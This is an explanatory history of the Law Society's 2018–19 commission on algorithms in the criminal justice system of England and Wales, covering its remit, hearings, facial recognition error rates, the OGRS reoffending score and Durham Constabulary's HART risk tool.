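# The Law Society's 2018–19 commission on algorithms in the justice system

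## Who set up the commission and why

The Technology and the Law Policy Commission examined the use of algorithms in the justice system of England and Wales. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, launched it on 14 June 2018 and published its findings a year later in Veale's *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (2019). The three commissioners were Christina Blacklaws, a solicitor about to become president of the Law Society; Sofia Olhede, a statistician; and Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics. They held four public hearings and examined tools that police forces and prisons already used, including software that predicts whether an arrested person will reoffend and cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. They found few explicit standards and little openness, and their many recommendations included a public register of such systems.

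At the launch, Blacklaws described an algorithm as "just a set of instructions to complete a task", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Law Society Launches Public Policy Commission on Algorithms + Justice*. Veale borrows a stricter definition from a computer science textbook: a well-defined computational procedure that turns input values into output values. Such a procedure might turn past crime records into a patrol schedule, or a photograph into a name. In a rule-based system, a person writes the steps by hand, as in a flowchart. Even if there are thousands of steps, a patient reader could trace any result back to a written instruction.

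Designers use machine learning when they have no rule that captures the link they want. They supply examples and a measure of success, and the software adjusts itself until its outputs score well. For example, to forecast reoffending, they would feed in the records of people arrested years ago, each labelled to show whether that person offended again. The software finds the combinations of age, record and circumstances that went with the label, and applies them to the next person brought into custody. This is called supervised learning; other methods look for clusters in unlabelled data, or learn by trial and feedback. The result may predict better than any hand-written rule, but nobody may be able to interpret it. Veale also counts linear regression, a statistical technique more than a century old, as machine learning. The commission used the term "algorithmic system" to cover both hand-written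 and learned procedures, along with the rules and people around them.

### A body without powers

The Law Society represents solicitors and advocates for access to justice and the rule of law, according to its *About us* page. Statute also makes it the regulator of solicitors, but it has delegated that work to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), its wholly owned but independent subsidiary. Under the SRA's *Delegation framework*, the SRA now approves and enforces the rules for solicitors. A Law Society commission therefore could not make rules for solicitors, or for police forces, over which the Law Society has no authority.

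The commission also could not summon anyone. A House of Commons select committee can send for people, papers and records under its standing orders, but the commission could only ask, and police forces and software companies were free to refuse. Any influence it had would depend on who took part and how good its argument was.

The Law Society's commission can be confused with the Law Commission, a separate body that Parliament created in 1965. The Law Commission's *About us* page describes a statutory independent body that keeps the law under review and recommends reforms to government. The two have become easier to confuse since September 2025, when the Law Commission took on a separate project about automated decisions by public bodies as part of its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). Law Commission staff called a legal framework for such decisions arguably "the most significant current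 challenge in public law", as Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reported.

### Where the idea came from

Legal IT Insider's *Police are innovating in silos* credits the idea to Sophia Adams Bhatti, the Law Society's director of legal and regulatory policy, and Veale lists her first on the credits page, as "Commission creator and director". She had joined the Law Society from the Competition and Markets Authority in July 2016, according to Legal IT Insider's *Have a say* (2018). Legal IT Insider's *Wavelength hires Sophia Adams Bhatti* mentions that she had also been acting head of strategy at the Financial Conduct Authority. Her background in regulating markets may help to explain why an inquiry into criminal justice gave so much attention to regulators and procurement.

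Press coverage at the time portrayed Blacklaws as the commission's leading figure. She announced the inquiry as vice-president and became president in early July 2018, the 174th person and fifth woman to hold the office, according to Exeter College, Oxford's *Exonian Christina Blacklaws appointed president of the Law Society* (2018). New Law Journal's *Blacklaws takes the reins* (2018) reports that her inaugural speech named technological innovation and social mobility as her priorities and presented the commission as part of her work on innovation. The commission was originally due to report in February 2019, well within her one-year term.

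She was open to new technology. She qualified in 1991, later set up a family law service for the Co-operative, and directed innovation at the law firm Cripps from 2014 (Law Gazette, 2018). Law Gazette also reported that during her presidency she accepted an invitation from a government minister, Lord Keen, to chair a panel promoting Britain as a centre for legal technology. The panel and the commission dealt mostly with different products, which limits the conflict a critic could see between promoting legal software abroad and investigating algorithms at home. The panel was concerned with the competitiveness of law firms, while the examples at the commission's launch came from policing.

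### The setting in 2018

Parliament had begun debating algorithms before the Law Society set up its commission. On 23 May 2018, three weeks before the launch, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Algorithms in decision-making*. The MPs wanted transparency to be the default wherever an algorithm affects the public, and a minister to oversee the government's use of such systems. They also asked the government to publish a list of the algorithms with significant impacts in use "within Central Government". Local police forces are not part of central government, so the list could have left out most of the tools that later worried the commission. Criminal justice took up only a small part of the report, which also covered health, social media and government data sharing. The Law Society knew the inquiry well, since Pavel Klimov, the chair of its Technology and the Law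 Group, had testified in November 2017. Durham Constabulary's head of criminal justice testified in December, according to the committee's witness list.

A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence had also reported that spring, calling for a code of conduct across all sectors. The Data Protection Act 2018 received royal assent on the day the MPs published their report. Part 3 of the Act set separate rules for police and other bodies that handle personal data for law enforcement, but no court had yet decided how those rules applied to risk scores or facial recognition matches.

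Live facial recognition was the most heated subject. In May the campaign group Big Brother Watch published the results of more than 50 freedom of information requests in *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018). The report quoted the policing minister, Nick Hurd, who had told Parliament in September 2017 that no legislation regulated the use of CCTV cameras with facial recognition. Fifteen organisations called on the police to stop using the technology. On the day the commission launched, Big Brother Watch revealed that it had instructed the law firm Leigh Day to act against the Metropolitan Police (the Met), Law Gazette reported. A crowdfunding appeal for that challenge raised £8,500 from 283 backers, according to Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners urge Met to drop “disastrous” facial recognition* (2019). Botsford reported in *Regulate the robots?* that the civil liberties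 organisation Liberty was backing a second challenge, by the campaigner Ed Bridges against South Wales Police.

### The 98% figure

Blacklaws took the most striking number in her launch speech from this dispute. She said that at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival the Met's system was wrong "98% of the time" and had falsely alerted officers to a suspect on 102 occasions. The 98% figure is real, but it measures something narrower than it seems to and does not describe that event alone.

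The Met had told Big Brother Watch of 102 false matches and two correct ones, so 98.1% of the alerts were false. That is a share of alerts, not of the faces that the cameras scanned, as The Register's *Zero arrests, 2 correct matches, no criminals* (2018) pointed out about the same statistics. The two shares differ greatly because almost nobody in a crowd is on a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the software wrongly matches one in every thousand, producing 100 false alerts. If it also correctly matches two people on the watchlist, 100 of the 102 alerts are false, again 98%, although the software has judged 99.9% of the crowd correctly. A recent police trial gives a more extreme case. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition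 cameras at London stations* (2026). All of the trial's alerts were therefore false, although the software had wrongly matched only one face in over 330,000.

Both measures are useful. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are right, and in 2017 they almost never were. Someone on the way to the Carnival would care more about the chance of being falsely matched, which was far lower than the share of alerts that were wrong. Neither measure shows how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

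The 102 false alerts came from all the Met's trials up to that point: the Carnivals of 2016 and 2017 and Remembrance Sunday 2017. IT Pro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* gives 95 for the 2017 Carnival alone. With one correct match there, 95 of the 96 alerts were false, or 99%. Blacklaws's count was therefore seven too high, but her rate was nearly right. Silicon Republic's *UK police facial-recognition tools incorrect in more than 90pc of cases* also attributed all 102 to the 2017 Carnival. The word "suspect" was inaccurate too. The Remembrance Sunday watchlist consisted of 42 people known for frequently contacting public figures, none of them wanted for arrest. The police no longer wanted the person correctly matched at the Carnival, but their list was out of date.

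The Met rejected the term "false positive", arguing that officers check each alert before acting. Even so, police told Big Brother Watch that they had stopped around five wrongly matched people on one day of the 2017 Carnival. Blacklaws's figure also came from early trials. *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*, an independent academic study, counts ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. By 2025 the Met's commissioner had conceded that the algorithm's performance was limited at those first two Carnivals, according to SAN's *UK police deploy facial recognition at London’s Notting Hill Carnival*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the technology in the year to September 2025.

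### The commissioners and what they said

Adams Bhatti chaired the launch discussion, which included the three lead commissioners. Blacklaws told the audience that there was nothing wrong with algorithms in themselves, and that they could do some human tasks more efficiently. The problem, she said, is when nobody knows what data a decision is based on. She wanted people to be able to have such decisions reviewed and to appeal against them. She also warned that a business "focused on profit" may make different choices when building these tools than an organisation that exists to deliver justice, according to Legal IT Insider's *Law Society commission to review the impact of big data and AI* (2018).

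Olhede, who directed the Centre for Data Science at University College London, thought the main issue was bias, which she traced to how people collect data. For example, anyone who judged an event's impact by the number of tweets about it would measure the groups that tweet most, and could miss the people the event had hurt. She also said that some predictive methods are hard to explain, and that nobody can be "mathematically fair to all at all times".

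A tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Suppose 100 people are arrested in each group, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. The tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 80% of those flagged in each group do reoffend, so by that measure it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the reoffending rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can make the groups equal on every such measure at once. Statistics cannot settle which kind of equality matters most, so somebody has to decide.

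Delacroix, of Birmingham Law School, had no doubt that algorithmic tools would transform the justice system, and thought this a good thing, but she expected them to gradually change people's values. If people get used to leaving judgments to a system, they may stop revising them, and moral habits that would otherwise have changed with society stay as they were when the software was built. She applied the same idea to court cases in an interview for Legal Futures' *Ethical risks of using algorithms in justice system under spotlight*. Software that predicts outcomes learns from past judgments. If it discourages people from bringing claims that have usually failed, judges get fewer chances to decide such a claim differently, and the "slow, organic evolution" of the law could stall. A week earlier the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Burnett, had called the same predictive ability one of the most exciting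 developments of the age. Solicitors have always advised clients to drop weak cases, so the worry depends on many people getting the same odds from one widely used program instead of consulting advisers who disagree with one another.

Her practical proposals were modest. She distinguished tasks that a machine can properly take over from those where it should only assist a person. Her example was a divorce app modelled on one for parking fines. She said that a fine and the loss of a child are "altogether different matters", and that an automated system may well miss that one of the parties is vulnerable. She also doubted that publishing source code helps the public much. She preferred that designers document their choices, such as which factors they used to train the system.

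The reporter from Artificial Lawyer, a site that covers legal technology, asked whether not using algorithms might also carry risk. The panel seemed to agree that it could, because in some cases people make worse decisions when they ignore what a machine finds in the data. The only account of this exchange is by the reporter, who openly hoped that regulation would not hold the industry back, and it includes no example from the panel. The point is still sound as far as it goes, because a custody officer working from instinct also makes mistakes, and usually nobody measures how often.

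Three guest commissioners joined the other three: Andrea Coomber, director of JUSTICE, a law reform and human rights charity; Sir William Blair of Queen Mary University of London, a former High Court judge; and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*. Olivier Roth, the Law Society's adviser on domestic human rights and constitutional law, ran the project. The lead author, Michael Veale, had already written with Irina Brass about machine learning in public administration. None of the six commissioners came from a police force or a company that sold such software, so the commission had to get both points of view from witnesses, who did not have to appear.

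## How the remit came to be criminal justice

The commission began with a much wider subject than the one it reported on. At the launch in June 2018, the Law Society promised to review how technology and data affect human rights and justice. Legal IT Insider reported that the main question was what framework for big data and algorithms could protect human rights and people's trust in the justice system. Blacklaws also asked what financial and social harm skewed algorithms cause, when it is appropriate to use algorithms at all, and what oversight they need. The commission planned to look first at AI in legal practice, policing and prisons.

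But its three examples all came from policing, which suggested a narrower subject. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted arrested people by their risk of reoffending. Kent Police had used PredPol, a program that American researchers developed with the Los Angeles police, to map where crime was likely. The third example was live facial recognition.

The Law Society covered legal practice in a separate paper, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the legal profession* (2018). Law Gazette reported that the society published it on the day the commission launched, though the society's website dates it to 1 May. The paper surveyed software that analyses documents and contracts or predicts the outcome of cases. According to Legal Futures' *AI “will help law firms make business decisions”, says Law Society report*, it also forecast that managers of law firms would rely increasingly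 on AI for strategic decisions. The commission therefore had less reason to cover legal practice.

The call for evidence, reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Law Society Call For Evidence* (29 June 2018), still invited submissions on algorithms in the justice system as a whole. None of the eight questions for the first hearing mentioned police, prisons or crime. Global Legal Post's notice of that hearing, *Law Society seeks solution to use of algorithms in UK justice system*, described the same scope and said the commissioners would ask whether and how such algorithms should be regulated.

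The earliest sign of a narrower remit is an interview with Adams Bhatti in Thomson Reuters' *Examining the role of AI in the courts* (2018), published on 17 August, three weeks after the first hearing. According to the article, the commission "decided to focus on criminal justice at the outset". Her reasons were the amount of research under way, the many practical and human rights applications, and implications that nobody had yet worked through. The article does not specify who made the decision or when, and the Law Society does not appear to have published a record of it.

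"At the outset" could mean that criminal justice was the subject from the beginning, which fits badly with the call for evidence, or that it was to come first, with other areas to follow. Law Gazette had reported in June that algorithms in the justice system, such as those that help decide which offenders avoid custody, would be "among the first items on the agenda". If the plan was to cover other areas later, the report ended up covering only criminal justice.

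In the final report, published in June 2019, Veale explains the focus on criminal justice by writing that the challenge was large, and that criminal justice decisions affect individuals so heavily that fair results and a good process matter to all of society. The commission's three objectives, listed just before this explanation, still refer to the whole justice system of England and Wales. They were to investigate current and future uses of algorithmic systems, to examine ethical and human rights principles against what computing makes possible, and to advise developers and users on how to identify, prevent and mitigate harm. In its *Law Society Report* (2019), the law firm Lewis Silkin called the result "surprising" given the breadth of the enquiry.

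An annex lists 21 lines of enquiry, with a different emphasis again. None mentions police, prisons or courts, while eight concern the companies that make or sell the technology. The commission wanted to know, for example, how industry had reacted to fears about uncontrolled AI, what responsibilities developers and suppliers have, how the profit motive affects decisions about ethics, and whether business would prefer local, national or global solutions. Only one line is about citizens' role in setting future norms. The recommendations deal with companies mainly as suppliers to public bodies and do not address what business would prefer.

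### What counts as an algorithm

The commission came to cover a wider range of technology even as its subject narrowed. Adams Bhatti told Thomson Reuters that the exercise should focus on the power of machine learning, and the lines of enquiry refer to "AI-based technologies". The final report also covers systems that follow rules written by people.

Veale thinks the textbook definition of an algorithm is useful to computer scientists but leaves the algorithm's purpose in the background. He therefore starts from the problem, which is the relationship somebody wants between inputs and outputs, and defines an algorithm as a procedure that achieves it. This draws attention to the person who chose the problem. A police force that wants to predict crime, for example, does not have a record of every crime. As Delacroix explained to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's inquiry,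 *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), forces often use arrests as a substitute, although most crimes never lead to one and the police arrest some groups disproportionately. A program may therefore predict arrests very well and still predict crime poorly.

The broad definition let the commission examine tools that their owners might not have called algorithms. The Met said its staff filled in the Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, by hand and without advanced algorithms. The commission included it anyway, noting Amnesty International's finding that 78% of the people listed were black and 35% had never committed a serious offence.

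The definition has no lower limit, since a spreadsheet that adds up unpaid fines also turns inputs into outputs. The commission therefore had to rely on a second test, how much a system affects people's lives, and it left the exact threshold for its proposed national register to a later consultation.

### A score from 1996

The best argument for the broad definition is the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which prisons and probation services use to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend within two years. Probation staff have had a version since 1996. John Copas, a statistician at the University of Warwick, created the first version by applying logistic regression to the records of tens of thousands of offenders.

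Logistic regression gives each fact about a person a weight and adds the weights up. It then converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a 50% chance, a total of 1 gives 73%, and a total of −1 gives 27%. The computer calculates the weights that best fit what happened to past offenders. Because probation staff had little technology in the 1990s, the developers rounded the weights. In one early version, a woman scored −3 and a man 0, while the type of offence changed the score by between −12 points for a sexual offence and +6 for a drugs offence.

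Another factor, the Copas rate, reflects how quickly someone has built up a record. Six convictions in three years produce a higher rate than six in twenty years. The fourth version, current when the commission reported, applies the rate only to people with at least three convictions or other sanctions, to avoid bias against first-time offenders. The developers fitted that version to the records of about 1.8 million offenders. It uses facts such as age, gender, type of offence and number of previous sanctions, but nothing about a person's present circumstances.

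Such a simple score can have large effects. It partly determines which of seven supervision tiers an offender is placed in, and a score of 75% or more puts someone in the third-highest tier or higher. It also affects how much work goes into a pre-sentence report, which advises the court on how to deal with an offender. In 2004 a score below 31% was one of the conditions for a quick, same-day report. By 2007 officials had raised the "low risk" threshold to 76%, so a score of 60% was above the threshold in 2004 but below it three years later. The formula alone would not reveal this change, which is a good reason to count the surrounding rules as part of the system.

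People still disagree about whether OGRS is AI. Veale calls logistic regression "a coarse form of machine learning". In *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) write that the Offender Assessment System (OASys), the wider assessment that includes OGRS, "does not incorporate AI", but they include "statistical prediction models" in their list of AI technologies. The civil liberties group Statewatch calls OASys an AI system in its headline *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, avoids the question by listing OGRS among "algorithmic tools".

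A rule that applied only to "AI" would let officials settle this disagreement, and they could exclude a score that affects hundreds of people a day. When the commission reported, the Ministry of Justice was considering more advanced methods for the score, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Under a narrow definition, OGRS might have come under scrutiny only after such a switch, even though staff would have used the score in the same way before and after. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report that OGRS was recently renamed the All Reoffending Predictor.

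Including the old score also gave the commission a standard for judging newer tools. The ministry had published the weights, along with figures on how well the score worked for different groups. It did not publish the weights again each time it refitted the model, and no law clearly required it to publish any. The commission knew of no campaign group that had analysed the weights. Veale calls the scheme "institutionally strong, but in statutory terms, weak", meaning that its good practices depended on officials choosing to continue them.

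### The edges of the inquiry

Even within criminal justice, the commission covered some areas only lightly. The courts were undergoing a £1.2 billion modernisation programme, which included plans to let people plead guilty online to offences such as not paying for a television licence and be convicted automatically. The report gives the programme little more than a page and says its systems are likely to be "simplistic rule-based algorithms", but the commission's own definition of an algorithm did not exclude simple systems. An automatic conviction is also a more direct use of an algorithm than a risk score that an officer can ignore. The legal futurist Richard Susskind told the commission that machines might make some judicial decisions, though only "many years hence".

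Digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of electronic evidence, got slightly more space. The commission had not focused on it, and Veale regrets that few submissions dealt with it. He repeats a case that the judge Sir Brian Leveson described to a House of Lords committee. A company recovered messages from a wiped phone, and its scientist refused to tell the defence how, partly because the method was commercially confidential. A defendant in that position cannot test the evidence. The commission acknowledged the Lords committee's work on the subject and recommended only that the public sector keep enough expertise.

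The commission was also cautious about the software that police use to copy the contents of phones. The campaign group Privacy International had identified 26 UK forces with this technology. Veale doubts that victims, let alone suspects, can freely consent when the police ask for their phones, and finds the legal position uncertain. But the commission declined to "weigh in in detail" on whether the searches were lawful, and proposed that a working group look into the question.

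Family and employment law dropped out of the remit, and none of the commission's recommendations specifically addresses either area. In her launch-day interview with Legal Futures, Delacroix had named these as the areas that particularly concerned her. Besides the divorce app, she described one that a former student had built in Canada to help people who had lost their jobs claim compensation. She thought it could help many people exercise their rights, but wanted them to see a human first.

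### Gains and losses

The narrower subject made it easier to give specific advice. Almost every system in the report serves a public body, so the same laws on human rights, equality and data protection apply to most of them. Contract software and divorce apps would also have brought in consumer law and the regulation of solicitors. The commission also focused on an area where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty and where there had been little public discussion. Delacroix told the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that British police had used predictive tools since about 2004 or 2005, at first for burglary, through many local initiatives but without a national debate.

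In September 2019 the Law Society published a separate report on technology and access to justice, which covered some of what the commission had left out. Its researchers assessed 50 initiatives and interviewed more than 45 people, according to Legal IT Insider's *The Law Society's Technology, Access to Justice and the Rule of Law*. They concluded that technology could help but would not by itself make the legal system accessible.

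Veale suggests that the commission's recommendations could be useful in other areas of justice, and Lewis Silkin agreed that many of the broader themes apply equally to commercial litigation. But in evidence to the commission, the barrister Matthew Lavy imagined a civil dispute over £20, which no court could hear at a sensible cost. The realistic choice is then between an algorithm that cannot explain its decision and no decision at all, and he thought the parties might prefer the algorithm. A criminal defendant does not face that choice, because the state has to provide a hearing with or without software. A strict duty to explain every result protects that defendant, but might leave the person owed £20 with no remedy.

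## How the commission gathered and weighed evidence

The commission heard its first witnesses on 25 July 2018, six weeks after its launch, at the Law Society's building in Chancery Lane. The session covered algorithms already in use in the justice system. Academics in artificial intelligence, data science and human rights spoke first. Michael Barton, chief constable of Durham Constabulary, then defended his force's use of HART.

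Lorna McGregor, director of the Human Rights Centre at Essex University, told the commissioners that support for regulation grows as people learn more about big data analytics, Law Gazette reported. Roger Bickerstaff, a technology partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, was one example. He had doubted the need for regulation until the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His change of mind is weak evidence about the public, and the account of McGregor's testimony mentions no survey. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, said that the Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a right to information about automated decisions but exempts criminal justice. A suspect therefore cannot demand from the police the kind of explanation that a lender may have to give someone its software has turned down.

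The second session took place on 12 November 2018, later than planned. According to 4 Pump Court (2018), the barristers' chambers of one of the witnesses, it was to cover how algorithms are made, sold and used, as well as future developments. Much of the testimony was about ethics. Mr Justice Knowles, a High Court judge, wanted an ethical and legal framework for AI and thought finance had shown what happens without one. Legal Futures' *High Court judge* also reports his argument that businesses have a reason to adopt ethical codes because they ultimately fail without them. That reason applies poorly to the police, who do not compete for customers.

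Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, agreed about the framework but saw no point in one unless somebody could check that an algorithm complied with it. He called audit "absolutely crucial" and said it was still at an early stage. His committee had decided against a new AI regulator, preferring to leave enforcement to existing ones such as the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Neither supervises police forces, so his answer left open who would audit a tool like HART.

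Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, asked whether algorithms should meet higher standards than people do, since a failing AI system could do far more damage than one person's mistake. The barrister Matthew Lavy described how low human standards can be, recalling minor road accident claims he had argued early in his career. The judges had no time to read the papers, and clients who lost did not understand why. He suggested that software comparing the accident records of the road and the car could at least give them a reason. But that reason would be based largely on other people's accidents, and the commission later listed judging individuals by their resemblance to others among the dangers it identified.

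Benoit Van Asbroeck, also of Bird & Bird, said that uncertainty about who owns datasets could prevent developers from training algorithms on them. He proposed a non-exclusive ownership right combined with a right of access, according to the Law Gazette. The commission did not include this idea in its recommendations. Veale did use another of Van Asbroeck's points, that even a little personal data brings a whole dataset under data protection law.

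Burkhard Schafer, a law professor at Edinburgh, suggested at one of the sessions that legal AI could be certified the way the profession certifies practitioners. He also considered what this would mean for the Law Society and for insurers, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Burkhard Schafer gives evidence*. One difficulty is that a certificate would lose much of its value whenever the developers retrained the system.

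The next session was due in London on 14 February 2019, to discuss a framework for governing algorithms. The Law Society had originally announced three sessions, and 4 Pump Court still gave that number in October, although Law Gazette had written of four as early as July. The commission held four. The date and place of the remaining session are uncertain. If the timetable held, it took place after 14 February, when the report was already behind schedule. It may have been in Wales, since the list of contributors is not alphabetical and six of nine consecutive names belong to people from Welsh universities or South Wales Police. But those six could equally have sent written evidence or given interviews.

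### Durham's forecasts

Barton's evidence gave the commission its most detailed case. Durham police had set up Checkpoint because prosecuting someone for a minor crime, such as possessing drugs, may make them more likely to reoffend. The police offer some of the people they arrest a four-month programme, with help for problems such as addiction or poor mental health, and do not prosecute those who complete it. The programme lasts only four months because the police have six months to bring a charge and want to keep the threat of one until the programme ends.

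Checkpoint is for people at medium risk, whom custody officers found hard to identify. People at low risk would probably stay out of trouble without it, and people at high risk might commit a murder or a robbery if they were put on the scheme instead of being prosecuted. Barton told the commission that his officers tended to be cautious and to rate people as riskier than the data justified.

Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge built HART. They trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, using 34 facts about each, mostly about the person's criminal history. HART is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees to rate a person as low, moderate or high risk. A high rating means the person is forecast to commit a serious offence within two years. A moderate rating made someone eligible for Checkpoint.

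Barton said that HART only supported decisions and would never make the nuanced decisions that custody officers make. He joked that he was pleased when people objected to it, "because that means you trust the cops". He also reported that fewer than 5% of participants had failed Checkpoint, a figure that Veale repeats. That rate is encouraging for Checkpoint but is little help in judging HART, because it covers only the months of the programme and is not compared with the rate for participants whom officers chose without the software.

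Other parts of Barton's evidence made it harder to regard HART as mere support. He acknowledged that people may lack the confidence or knowledge to overrule an algorithm. Veale adds that HART might have more influence when no skilled custody officer was on shift, which is also when nobody would be well placed to notice a mistake.

### The Mosaic dispute

The sharpest objection to HART concerned Mosaic data that Durham had bought. Mosaic, a product of the credit reference company Experian, sorts every UK household into 66 types for marketing and similar purposes. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, another commission witness, called categories such as "Asian heritage" "really quite offensive and crude", Law Gazette reported. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, from Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, gives more examples, including a type called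 "Disconnected Youth" and a profile of "Low Income Workers" as heavy television viewers with names like Terrence and Denise.

Experian rejected the criticism, saying that Mosaic draws on more than 450 variables from proprietary, public and trusted outside sources. But Carlo was objecting to what the company made of the data, not the amount of data it used. Durham said it had stopped using Mosaic. The force also stressed that HART did not use race as a predictor, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. This is a weak defence for any version that included Mosaic, because Mosaic's "Asian Heritage" household type conveys much of the same information.

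HART also used postcodes. Fair Trials points out that a 2017 study of the tool had already described a problem with this. If the police respond to forecasts by concentrating on high-risk postcodes, they will arrest more people there. The next version is then trained on those arrests and rates the same postcodes as even riskier. Veale compares the use of location to redlining in the United States, where a person's address closely mirrored their ethnicity. He also thinks it is problematic for the police to reuse a data broker's records when the broker may have collected them unlawfully.

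### The promised comparison

Barton told the first session that Durham was halfway through a pilot to find out whether officers or the algorithm forecast better, and promised to publish peer-reviewed results. The commission could not have used those results because it reported four months before the last of them were due. The pilot covered people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017 and followed each person for two years, so its last results were due in October 2019.

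Preliminary results appeared in January 2022, ahead of the full study. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART put 53.8% of people in the right category and custody officers 52.2%. The gap was wider on some measures. Of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8% as high risk and officers 81.2%. HART's low-risk ratings were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for officers' ratings. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge criminologist who oversaw the study, concluded that experienced officers do quite well but that HART did noticeably better and was more consistent.

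HART sorted people into three categories, so choosing at random would be right only a third of the time, and its 53.8% accuracy was better than the coin flip to which Fair Trials compared it. A tougher test would be to give everybody the most common rating, but Thompson does not report the category shares needed to work out how accurate that would have been. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* reports that an earlier independent validation found HART about 63% accurate, so the 53.8% result is still disappointing.

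HART could identify nine in ten serious offenders and still be wrong almost half the time because its designers cared more about some errors than others. Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, thought the worst error was to rate a dangerous person as low risk. Suppose 10 of 100 arrested people will commit a serious offence. A tool that rates 30 people as high risk can identify nine of the ten, but it is wrong about the other 21. Fair Trials says HART was designed to overestimate risk. If so, the designers built in some of the caution Barton had complained of in his officers, and some people lost the chance of Checkpoint because of it.

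Durham says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials says HART was used until 2021. Its freedom of information request showed that HART had assessed 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times, although the figures for the three risk levels add up to 400 more than that total. About 15% of the ratings were high. Durham has not released figures on how many people it charged or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment, so nobody outside the force can tell how much the ratings affected those decisions. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, a peer-reviewed paper accepted in May 2026, describes HART as a tool that Durham "previously developed and used".

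### Documents, interviews and a map

Outside the hearings, the commission interviewed experts, invited written submissions and read published research. Mike Edwards, a policing lecturer at the University of South Wales, told the commission that South Wales Police were exploring the use of algorithms to analyse the social media accounts of offenders and potential offenders. For most other systems, Veale relied on academic evaluations, campaigners' reports and answers to freedom of information requests.

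The commission also published an interactive map of known deployments, which marked predictive policing in red, facial recognition in yellow, risk assessment in purple, case management in blue and "unknown purposes" in green. An empty area did not prove that the local force used no algorithms. Veale writes that no central information existed on how many forces used such tools or for which crimes. In a 2016 study that asked every force, 14% said they used algorithms to analyse intelligence. Liberty sent police forces 90 requests in 2018 and received 14 positive answers.

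### Four kinds of danger

Veale organised the risks by taking three categories from the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski and adding a fourth. Instrumental dangers are harmful consequences, such as the postcode loop in Durham. Dignitary dangers can remain when a forecast is correct. HART rated people by their resemblance to others arrested years earlier, and someone who has changed may object to that whether or not they reoffend.

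Justificatory dangers concern whether a decision is legitimate and whether anyone can check it. The deputy chief constable of South Wales Police said that the force's facial recognition software came as "a sealed box", into which the force had no input. Officers using such software cannot tell a person they have stopped why it picked that person out. Systemic dangers, the category Veale added, arise when many parts of the justice system act together. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has held that several procedural defects can together make a trial unfair even if no single one would. A slightly biased patrol map, a cautious risk score and a rushed pre-sentence report might each be tolerable, but the same person may be subject to all three.

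The categories help show which dangers a remedy addresses. Durham dealt with part of the instrumental danger by dropping Mosaic, but this did not help a suspect who wanted to know how the model's decision trees had classified them. The scheme does not rank the dangers or estimate how often each occurs. The available evidence on frequency was mixed. Police officers in some roles seemed to follow their software closely, while officers in others strongly disliked it. Veale took that finding from interviews he and two colleagues had conducted for an earlier paper.

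### Who gave evidence

Veale's summary mentions interviews with over 75 experts and over 82 written submissions, while his introduction says there were over 80 submissions. The Law Society's *Algorithm use in the criminal justice system report* refers to 75 "expert contributors", which could include people who only wrote in or spoke at a hearing. One trade report gave a figure of about 121 interviews.

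The annex does not settle how many people the commission interviewed. It thanks those who gave oral or written evidence or an interview. It has 72 entries but names only 70 people, because Hannah Knox and Vicky Kemp each appear twice. The list is incomplete, since it omits Mr Justice Knowles, whose testimony was reported in two publications. Even if every interviewee were on it, there would be fewer than 75 interviewees.

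Academics were the largest group, with 20 of the 70 people listed under a university. Only three came from police forces: Barton, David Powell of Hampshire Police and Inspector Scott Lloyd of South Wales Police. About ten worked for technology companies, several of which sold software to lawyers. Chris de Silva came from NEC, which supplied all three police facial recognition trials that the commission examined. Nobody came from PredPol, Accenture or Experian, whose products Veale also discusses. Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the race equality charity BTEG each had one representative.

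The list of witnesses includes no custody officer and nobody from the prison or probation services. It also doesn't identify anyone as having been scored or matched by one of these systems. Such a witness could have told the commission whether the police had mentioned the score and whether they had given the person any chance to dispute it. Fair Trials was still asking both questions about HART three years later.

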